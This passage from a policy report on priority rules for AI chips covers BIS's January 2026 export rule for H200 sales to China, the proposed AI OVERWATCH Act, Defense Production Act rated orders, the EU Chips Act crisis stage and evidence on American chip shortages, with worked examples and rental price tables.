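The American count is cumulative, running from when the chip "started shipping to commercial U.S. customers" to the time of the license application. For the Chinese side, the rule's text says only "aggregate", but BIS's summary refers to aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau, so earlier sales should count there too. Otherwise an exporter could claim another 200,000 with every application.

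A cumulative count treats an old chip generously. Suppose American customers buy a chip heavily for a year, buy less of it in the next, and then move on to a newer model:

| Year | Shipped for US use | US total since launch | Most that China may have received in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 400,000 | 200,000 |

If the exporter has sold no units to China by the start of the third year, it can send 200,000 there that year, even if it makes no others that year. A cap that compared each year's sales would have allowed none. The allowance stops growing once Americans stop buying, but it never shrinks, even if American customers have discarded all their chips.

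This makes the cap a poor protection for American buyers. Those who have moved on to a newer chip need the production lines, which the cap doesn't affect, more than a reserved share of the old chip. The cap works better as a lifetime limit on the computing power that China gets from a given chip model. BIS gives this as one of its reasons, saying it did not want the destination country's computing capabilities to exceed those of the United States.

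The cap rules out a chip designed only for China, because the cap is half of the chip's U.S. volume, which would be zero. According to BIS's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The binding text doesn't include this requirement, so it is unclear whether a chip that went on sale in the United States later in 2026 could qualify.

The cap is a loose quota. The Effective Altruism Forum analysis estimates that it would allow in the equivalent of about 900,000 H200s, which implies American shipments of about 1.8 million. The analysis compares this with Huawei's potential 2026 output, equivalent to 390,000 H200s, an average of several estimates compiled by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By these estimates, even the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory would nearly triple the supply.

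### Screening customers and testing chips

The other certifications are about security. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military intelligence or weapons uses, and that no party BIS has barred on those grounds will get remote access to them. It must also obtain a description of the Chinese customer's know-your-customer checks, pass it to BIS, and describe the physical security of the site.

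If the customer plans to rent out the computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users who are located in one of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. The customer may not give model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to any user not named in the license application unless BIS agrees. The exporter gets much of this information from the customer, so it is vouching for the customer even though it may never see the customer's internal records.

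Testing is the only part of the certification in which an outsider examines something directly. The laboratory must have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses the sample and confirms that the chip's TPP, bandwidths and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it names another. But the laboratory tests only chips, and nobody outside the government has to examine the exporter's order book or its claims about factory capacity.

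### How BIS checks the claims

BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using any methods it deems appropriate. This power is broad, but the rule sets no audit schedule or standard of proof. BIS can compare the shipment figures with the company's sales records and its statements to investors. It can also check a claim that American orders will arrive on time, at least afterwards, by asking the customers.

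BIS has much less information for checking the claim about factory capacity. The quarterly foundry reports, the natural source, leave out chips made for Nvidia and AMD, so BIS would have to ask TSMC separately or take the exporter's word.

The supply test has no penalty of its own, so the general provisions of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issued the rule, apply. The Act prohibits making false or misleading statements to the Commerce Department and concealing material facts. BIS can revoke the license, bar the company from exporting, and impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For a $300 million sale (10,000 chips at $30,000 each), the fine could reach $600 million. Willful violations are crimes, and individuals can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison.

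These penalties are heavy enough to deter a false shipment count, which BIS can check against records. A false statement about capacity is harder to prove, because BIS would have to show what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. An exporter that made a reasonable but wrong guess would probably face little risk of a penalty.

### A supply test without public notice

The most obvious difference between the January rule and a right of first refusal is that nobody tells American buyers about the sale. The startup in the earlier example would never hear of the 10,000 chips going to China. If it happened to place an order at the right time, the exporter would have to put that order first, but only if the Chinese sale would delay it. The startup could not claim the specific chips being sold to China.

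The university with the overdue order for 100 chips would also be in a weaker position under the January rule. Under the Senate's GAIN AI Act, its order would have blocked the whole sale whatever the reason for the delay. The January rule's test is whether the export would cause a delay. If the university's chips were late because of a failed component, and stopping the Chinese sale would not bring them any sooner, the exporter could still certify that the export would not cause a delay. This is fairer to the seller, and it removes the risk that a single purchase order could block exports throughout a shortage.

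The rule also leaves BIS as the only enforcer. A university whose order is late doesn't know that an export application is pending, and the rule gives it no procedure for objecting. BIS hears about American demand mainly from the company that wants to export. A public notice would have delayed the exporter by several weeks and perhaps revealed some of its commercial secrets, but it would have given BIS a second source of information about that demand.

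### Licenses, shipments and China's import controls

For months the rule had almost no effect. On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). A day later Nvidia said it had a license to export a small number there, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25 percent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

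By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in all, but none had shipped, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. On July 14 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizable deliveries came in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks and that a few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments.

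Beijing was the main obstacle. Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. By August, China was issuing import licenses case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, more than the figure reported in May, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

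That condition is hard to meet under the American rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want chips in third countries. A Chinese company could not easily satisfy Beijing by putting the chips in Malaysia, for example. Hong Kong would work, because American export rules treat it as part of China. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Beijing wanted the hardware there.

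The public learned the scale of the licensing only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release license records for Nvidia and AMD. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. The roughly 20,000 chips that had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August are little more than 2 percent of the number approved.

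The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The rule uses BIS's own definition of a military end user, not the Pentagon's list, so the listing does not by itself make the exporters' certifications false. But the approvals suggest that BIS reads its definition narrowly. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its sales. If true, this casts doubt on a system in which exporters vouch for their customers.

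The approvals are close to the estimated cap of 900,000. If all of them were for H200s, Nvidia would have needed to ship about 1.76 million for American use first. The comparison is rough because some of the approvals were for AMD chips, which have a separate allowance. The cap, security concerns, or applications that BIS had not yet decided might each explain part of the gap between requests and approvals.

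None of this shows whether the supply test works. Twenty thousand chips are too few to make American customers wait noticeably longer, and the number is low because of Beijing's import policy, not because American orders came first. The rule would be properly tested only if China let in most of the chips BIS has approved and Nvidia had to make new ones to fill the orders. The rule appears unchanged since BIS wrote it. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office still described it as the administration's current policy.

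### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

BIS wrote the January rule without public comment and could withdraw it the same way. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put a supply test into law and make BIS accountable to Congress for it. The bill that Banks and Warren introduced in April is the most complete version, and negotiators have since changed at least the length of its ban on the most advanced chips.

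The U.S. Senate text requires BIS to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for a country of concern. BIS must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a copy of the application and the proposed license, with the quantity of chips, the buyer and the conditions. The period is 60 days for submissions between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away. BIS could not avoid the notice requirement by issuing a general license that covered many sales.

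The notice would go only to two committees, so an American startup would still not hear of the chips in time to ask for them. But the committees would see each proposed sale in advance, whereas in 2026 the public had to wait until November to learn what BIS had approved. The House Rules Committee version from June would let Congress block a sale by joint resolution, but this adds less than it seems to because the president can veto the resolution.

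The April bill would also require BIS to certify more than it now asks of exporters. BIS would have to certify that chips and memory are available to Americans and that the sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. The second requirement resembles the purpose of the 50 percent cap but sets no numerical limit. The cap is also missing from the list of key provisions that Banks's office published in July, although the list includes American supply, foundry capacity and remote access. The cap would presumably survive only as part of BIS's rule, which BIS could change.

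The bar on more powerful chips would leave the supply test covering only the H200 and other chips from before 2026, a small set that no new model of comparable power could join. The April text bars chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, most chips first sold after January 1, 2026, and any chip with a performance density of 21 or more if its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200 falls outside all three bans, though its density of about 19 is close to the limit.

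Americans will want these chips less every year, so the promise not to delay American orders for the same chip will become easy to keep. The cap will stay at half of past sales. The only part of the test that would still matter is whether making old chips for China takes factory lines and memory away from new chips for Americans, which is also the hardest part to verify. If the final ban covers only Blackwell-class chips, as The Business Times describes it, a new, weaker chip might still qualify for a license, and the supply test would matter more.

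Another clause in the April bill would have a more immediate effect by terminating every license BIS has already issued for covered chips to buyers tied to countries of concern. Exporters would lose any of the 879,000 approvals they had not yet used. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications, including those for the H200, until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could end the freeze in weeks or leave it in place for years. Banks's July list includes the strategy but not the license terminations or the general freeze. It describes an 18-month ban on only the most advanced chips.

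In July, long before the final text appeared, China denounced the plan to put the act into the defense bill, together with the Chip Security Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). According to The Business Times, the three chip bills also needed the consent of Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, who gave it in early December, shortly before leading the public hearing with Huang.

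The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, the House Rules Committee was to take up the text on December 9, and final votes in both chambers would follow. As of that day, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law, and BIS's January rule still governed the sale of H200s to China.

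## Government orders that put some buyers first

A right of first refusal and a supply test in export licenses apply only when a seller wants to export. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, gives the US government a stronger power that also covers domestic sales. The government can require a company to fill certain orders before all others.

### From the statute to an agency's rules

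Section 101 of the Act lets the president require companies to accept orders and fill them ahead of others when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for that purpose. The Act defines national defense to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

The main limit applies when the president uses section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any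 use of the priority power. The statute requires them only for controlling civilian distribution, so an agency that wants one batch of chips for a military program doesn't need the findings.

The Department of the Interior's new rule, *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), shows how an agency turns the statute into a working system. President Trump had given the department section 101 authority over energy, which only the Energy Department had held before. The rule has separate subparts on placing priority orders, helping buyers who have trouble getting them filled, allocating supplies, enforcing compliance, and hearing requests for exceptions and appeals. Another part covers a special power to increase domestic energy supplies. To use it, the department must find that the materials are scarce, critical and essential to energy work, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead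 without the order.

The Interior Department adopted the Energy Department's rules with minor edits because, under Section 101, agencies are to aim for a "consistent and unified" system. Those rules include the *Energy Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2011), which the Energy Department issued because Congress had told agencies in 2009 to publish their standards. Interior's version took effect when it was published on December 4, 2026, and the public has 60 days to comment on it.

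The Commerce Department is responsible for AI chips. It handles all materials, services and facilities that the president has not assigned to another department, according to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). BIS, which also decides on export licenses, runs the department's system for putting some orders first, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

### How a rated order works

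A rated order is one that a supplier must by law accept and fill before its other orders. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), government agencies can place rated orders, as can companies filling a rated order and anyone else an agency has specifically authorized. An AI company cannot put a rating on its own commercial order.

A guide from the Department of Commerce (2025) lists four things that the order must contain:

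- a priority rating, made up of the letters DO or DX and a symbol for the program
- the required delivery date or dates
- a signature or the name of an authorized person
- a statement certifying the order for national defense use and telling the supplier to follow the rules

A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Defense Department reserves DX for a small number of its most urgent programs. The program symbol ties the order to an approved purpose. A7, for example, stands for military electronics and communications equipment, but no symbol obviously covers training a commercial chatbot.

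The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order in writing and 10 to answer a DX order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets the buyer set a shorter deadline, within set limits, for emergency preparedness. A supplier in the United States must normally accept the order even if it has promised the goods to other customers, unless those customers' orders have equal or higher rank.

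If the supplier cannot meet the delivery date even after moving lower-ranked orders, it must reject that date and offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale and payment, provided it treats all customers alike. Under the rules in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, it cannot discourage rated orders by charging higher prices or setting different terms than for comparable unrated orders.

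A supplier that needs parts or materials from other American companies must place rated orders with them in turn. In its *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology tells its suppliers to pass the rating down to their own suppliers. The summary lists the maximum penalty for a willful violation of the Defense Production Act as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The prison term is a better deterrent than the fine, which is about a third of the price of one H200. The government can also ask a court to make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled its rated orders.

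A supplier that moves one customer ahead usually has to break a commitment to another. The Act protects the supplier from claims for damages if the delay results from following the rules. An order missing any of the four elements is unrated, and a supplier that gives it priority anyway has no protection. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to check the paperwork before the factory changes its schedule.

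### An order for 5,000 chips

Suppose an American chip designer receives 10,000 finished AI chips a month from its manufacturers and has sold its entire supply well into next year. A cloud provider is due 8,000 a month, a startup 500, and other customers 1,500. A defense agency then places a DO-rated order for 5,000 chips to be delivered in March.

Being sold out is no defense, because none of the other orders has a rating. If the agency had asked for the chips within a week and the designer could gather only 2,000 by then, it would have to refuse that date and offer the earliest one it could meet. For March it has 10,000 chips, so it must accept. It then has to take 5,000 chips from customers who were expecting them, but Commerce's guide doesn't specify how to divide the loss among unrated orders. The designer has at least three options:

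| Chips delivered in March | Original plan | Everyone loses the same share | Cloud provider takes the whole loss | Small customers lose theirs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense agency | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cloud provider | 8,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Startup | 500 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
| Other customers | 1,500 | 750 | 1,500 | 0 |

The startup has reason to worry about the last column because the cloud provider is the customer the designer most needs to keep happy. The GAIN AI Act would have stopped officials from choosing among American buyers. Under these orders, an official chooses only which buyer goes first, and the seller still ranks the rest.

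At the end of March, the designer still owes 5,000 chips, half a month's supply, and has no spare chips in later months to make them up. Unless someone cancels an order or production rises, later deliveries will also run about half a month late. The cloud provider can keep earning money from chips it already has, but a startup that planned to train its first model in March may have no chips to train it on.

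Renting from the same cloud provider might not help the startup, because it would compete with the provider's other customers for new machines. The startup is also unlikely to get compensation from the chip designer, even if its contract promised delivery in March, because the designer was following a valid rated order. The cloud provider received no rated order itself, so with its own customers it would probably have to rely on what its rental contracts say about supply delays.

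If a DX order for 2,000 chips arrived before the designer had filled the agency's DO order, and what was left of March's supply could not cover both, the DO order would in turn have to wait.

If the startup were building an AI system for the military under a rated order, it would have to place a rated order for the chips it needed, and that order would take priority over the cloud provider's unrated purchases. This is a sensible way to supply a weapons program, but it could also give contractors a valuable commercial advantage if agencies were careless about how many chips they really needed.

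For AI chips, a rated order mostly decides who gets the supply that reaches the American seller. The Commerce Department's rules don't apply outside the United States, so the chip designer could not use the rating to force TSMC's factories in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea to produce more or work faster. TSMC's plant in Arizona would have to accept a rated order.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

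While a rated order concerns a particular purchase, an allocation order lets the government control a company's output or use of a material more generally. Pillsbury describes three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received, such as 1,000 of the designer's 10,000 chips each month. A directive requires a company to take or avoid a specified action, such as selling abroad. An allotment caps the quantity that may go to a particular use.

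The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set standards for such orders, but Commerce did not use one to restrict exports until August 2026, when it covered tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries. On July 30, President Trump made the finding that the Act requires for controlling a civilian market. BIS then issued a directive that allows US persons to sell these materials only to other US persons for one year from August 27, 2026, but does not oblige anyone to sell.

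BIS published the directive without seeking comments first, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). Customs officers can hold export shipments while BIS reviews them. A seller can ask for an exception, for example if it faces unusual hardship or will send the material abroad only for processing and bring it back. BIS aims to answer within 14 days, but the seller must keep complying in the meantime unless BIS grants temporary relief. A seller that gets an exception still needs an export license if the material requires one.

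A similar directive for AI chips would be much stricter than the GAIN AI Act or the January 2026 rule. American buyers wouldn't have to request the chips by a deadline, and sellers couldn't gain the right to export by clearing their backlogs. An exporter may now send China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped for American use, but under the directive it would need permission to send any. It could also cover sales to allies, as the scrap directive does.

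The July finding covers only critical minerals and materials recovered from waste and used goods, so the president would need to make a new one for chips. It would be easy to argue that chips are scarce. It would be harder to show that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption, because the Pentagon can already use rated orders to move its own purchases to the front of the line. The statute would also require a president who wanted to reserve chips for American startups to explain why national defense depended on the startups getting them, though courts tend to defer to presidents on such questions.

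Geography would also be a difficulty, because an AI chip made in Taiwan for a data center in Malaysia may never enter the United States. Scrap dealers, by contrast, hold their material in the country, where customs can stop it. Export controls can apply to American-designed chips abroad, so they suit those sales better.

### The European crisis stage

The European Union has a comparable power in the European Chips Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, but it applies only in an emergency. Serious disruptions in supply, or serious obstacles to trade, must have caused significant shortages. Those shortages must also do serious harm by preventing the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, which include energy, transport, health, defense and digital infrastructure.

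The European Commission proposes activating the crisis stage, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decides by qualified majority. The Council must set an end date no more than 12 months away. A shortage that stopped hospitals from repairing equipment might meet the test, but a startup's nine-month wait for AI chips would fall far short of it.

Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can ask chip companies about their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. As a last resort, it can also require some of them to accept and prioritize orders for products that critical sectors need. Like American rated orders, these "priority-rated orders" override other contracts and protect the supplier from liability for breaches that are strictly necessary to comply.

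The European power covers fewer companies than the American one. It applies to factories that have a special status under the Act, and to other chip companies only if they accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. An American supplier can receive a rated order even if it has never had a subsidy. The European rules also require a fair and reasonable price, and they let a company object that it lacks the capacity or that the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden.

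The penalties are heavier than the American fine. A company that supplies false information risks up to €300,000. For ignoring a priority-rated order, the Commission can impose up to 1.5 percent of average daily turnover for each working day. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, this comes to:

€10,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.015 ≈ €411,000 a day

The power would have little effect on the supply of AI chips, because European factories mostly make other kinds of chips, such as those in cars and industrial equipment, and the Commission cannot order TSMC's plants in Taiwan to serve Europe first. The Act also requires a chip company established in the EU to tell the Commission if it becomes subject to another country's priority order.

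The Council did not activate the crisis stage in the Act's first two years. In September 2025 the Commission opened a public consultation on revising the Act. The European Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any change to the crisis powers.

### Whether the US power has reached AI chips

The Congressional Research Service reports that recent administrations have used the Defense Production Act for vaccines and medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and later for munitions, minerals, clean energy and other energy projects. Its examples do not include AI chips, and many involve subsidies rather than priority orders. Roque (2026) reports in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that President Trump invoked the Act in June 2026 so that munitions suppliers could work together on production problems without breaking antitrust law.

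Smaller uses are harder to rule out because a rated order is a purchase document that passes from buyer to supplier, and neither has to announce it. SkyWater's instructions to its suppliers suggest that ratings already reach parts of the chip industry, so a defense contractor may well have bought AI processors under a rated order. A general order reserving AI chips for American companies would be much easier to notice, because the president would have to make a finding about the civilian market.

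*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) links the Act to the ultimatum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic in February 2026. That dispute was about the government's use of AI, not about who should get chips. The government has also used the Act to demand reports from AI developers and cloud providers.

Pillsbury thinks the August directive on scrap may foreshadow orders in other sectors. The directive is a useful precedent for an administration that wants to restrict exports quickly. But the Trump administration has been approving H200 sales to China, so for now it has little reason to use the power against chip exports.

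### Expiry, reform and criticism

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. The authority lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then used the annual defense bill to extend it to September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would extend it again to December 11.

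The stopgap funding bill that followed became law on September 2 and funds the government through December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Like the draft, its text in the Congressional Record (2026) has a division for extending expiring laws. The government has also kept using the Act since September. President Trump invoked it for oil production in October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026), and Interior issued its rule in December. The Act therefore appears to be in force, but only until December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

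Parts of the system would survive another lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few sections that never expire, including 50 U.S.C. 4557, which protects against damages claims. Commerce's system is also based partly on the Military Selective Service Act, a separate law with its own power to prioritize orders, so some military orders could probably continue. Allocation orders like the one for scrap depend on the Defense Production Act itself.

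A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 30, 2031, and narrow section 101 so that the president could use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August.

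The limit could matter for routine military purchases, which currently need no declared emergency. It would do less to stop a president determined to intervene in the chip market, because the president can declare the national emergency. The Interior rule relies on an energy emergency that President Trump declared on his first day back in office, and a president could declare one about computing power almost as quickly.

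Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that a law meant for mobilizing industry in wartime has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow objects mainly to subsidies, which come from another part of the Act. Some of the original law's most intrusive powers are also gone, since Congress let the authority to requisition property and to set prices and wages expire in 1953. The government can use the Act to get chips before other buyers, but it must still pay for them.

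But the complaint about an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" also applies to section 101. The definition determines which buyers an agency may put first, and officials already describe AI as central to national security. A rated order for a missile program's processors is well within the Act's original purpose, but one reserving chips for a favored AI company would stretch that purpose. A customer whose own order was delayed as a result would have little chance of recovering its losses from the supplier.

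## Whether priority rules would relieve a shortage

The case for putting American buyers first has three premises: they are waiting for chips, exports make them wait longer, and a priority rule would shorten the wait. Transformer reports that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues there have been many more willing buyers than Nvidia chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have come "at the expense of customers elsewhere". CSIS also published one of the main attacks on the GAIN AI Act, so its own experts disagree.

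### Are American buyers waiting?

In October 2024, after meeting Nvidia's management, analysts at Morgan Stanley reported that the company had already sold the next 12 months' supply of Blackwell chips, its newest generation at the time. That figure compares orders with planned production and gives a rough idea of how long a new customer would wait. It doesn't show how many of the customers in line were American or had ordered more than they needed.

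In 2025 the White House and Nvidia both denied that there was a shortage. According to CSIS, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that the country would have ample chips for its plans in the next two years or so. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Kratsios was making a forecast, and Nvidia's statement could be true even in a severe shortage, because it describes whom the company serves first.

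When Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that August that everything was sold out, he added that AI startups were "really scrambling to get capacity". Nvidia's later distinction between chip sales and cloud rentals matters to a company that wants to buy servers. It is little comfort to a startup that rents, because for that startup a sold-out cloud is the shortage. By November, in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company was describing the clouds as sold out and citing power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as constraints. (Nvidia's fiscal years run almost a year ahead of the calendar.)

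The cloud companies mostly blamed electricity. Brookings quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, as saying in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later be chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company had spent the past few years short of space or power, not processors. This is the best evidence from 2025 against the first premise, since neither company had an obvious reason to play down a chip shortage. But Amazon and Microsoft are among Nvidia's largest customers, and a smaller company could have had enough space and power but too few chips.

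By August 2026 chips were clearly scarce, at least by Nvidia's account. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year", which an analyst on the call took to mean 100 percent growth in demand. Nvidia expected supply to let revenue grow by only about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. If this year's revenue is 100, the gap is:

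200 − 170 = 30

30 ÷ 200 = 15%

Roughly a seventh of the money customers wanted to spend would go unspent. This estimate uses forecasts from customers worldwide, not firm American orders. Some of the 70 percent revenue growth will also come from higher prices, so the number of chips will probably grow more slowly. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

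Memory is one reason for the gap. Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions" for memory and expected prices to rise further. But when an analyst asked the company to rank power, land, memory and wafers as constraints, it said the whole supply chain was under strain, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Huang said land, power and buildings often have to be secured two or three years ahead.

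Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments, which are its promises to buy from suppliers, rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). They reached $390 billion by November, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These commitments are good evidence that Nvidia expects to sell many chips, but they don't measure how long customers wait for them.

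Long delivery schedules can also give a false impression of a shortage. Amazon's cloud business is deploying another 2 million Nvidia processors between August 2026 and mid-2028. The last will arrive almost two years after the announcement, but those will be late only if Amazon wanted them sooner and had somewhere to put them.

Rental prices come closer to what small buyers experience. The H100 in this table is the H200's predecessor, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips:

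| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | H100 | $2.69 | Cloud rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power |
| September 7 | H100 | $3.28 | Same |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions at newer cloud companies |
| October 12–18 | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers |
| September 7 | B200 | $6.75 | Cloud rental price on Ornn |
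| November 28 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |
| November 28 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price |

The Ornn prices come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report that links the 22 percent rise to companies being unable to get enough newer chips. Old processors normally get cheaper when better ones arrive, so the rise is a sign of scarcity. But the H100's price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within a month. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the gap between them shows how much the reported price depends on whether one counts what sellers ask or what customers pay. The $3.28 and $2.74 figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that the price fell.

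Rent also covers installing the chip, cooling it and connecting it to power, so rents can rise while other chips sit in a warehouse because no building is ready for them.

In November Nvidia reported that customers were renewing multi-year H100 and H200 rentals at up to twice the original price, and that its chips were fully in use at every cloud provider it serves, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Within weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) found that rental prices in the last week of November fell for the B300 but rose for the B200, H100 and H200. A few weeks of unsold servers do not outweigh a year of rising rents. The servers could also have gone unsold because customers lacked sites with the power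 to run them.

American buyers were therefore probably short of working machines for much of 2026, and scarce chips were one cause among several. But the argument for priority depends on how long American orders took to arrive, and none of these figures measures that.

### Do exports make the wait longer?

An export delays an American order only if the two compete for something scarce. Suppose a seller has American orders for 60,000 B300s and can make 20,000 a month, so the last customer waits three months. A Chinese company then orders 10,000 H200s. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and each B300 carries 288. If memory is the bottleneck and both chips can use the same supply, canceling the Chinese order frees enough for about 4,900 B300s:

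10,000 × 141 = 1,410,000 gigabytes

1,410,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 4,900

That is about a quarter of a month's production, so the last American customer gets its chips roughly a week sooner. The same reasoning applies if the bottleneck is TSMC's production lines or its packaging. In other situations the American buyers gain less or nothing:

| When the seller drops the Chinese order | Extra B300s made | Extra chips running in the United States |
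|---|---|---|
| The H200s are not yet made and need the same scarce memory | 4,900 | 4,900 B300s |
| Same, but half the B300s go to buyers who have no power for them yet | 4,900 | 2,450 B300s at first |
| The H200s come from an older line, with parts the B300 can't use | 0 | 0 |
| The H200s are in stock and American buyers want 2,000 of them | 0 | 2,000 H200s |
| The H200s are in stock and no American buyer wants them | 0 | 0 |

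The dispute over whether H20 sales left Americans with fewer Blackwell chips was about whether the first or the third row applied. For the H200, the row depends on when the chips were made. The roughly 700,000 that Nvidia was thought to hold at the start of 2026 belong in the last two rows, while any it makes now are closer to the first. In the second row, a power connection helps a buyer more than priority for chips does, and Brookings would rather Congress worked on clean energy for data centers.

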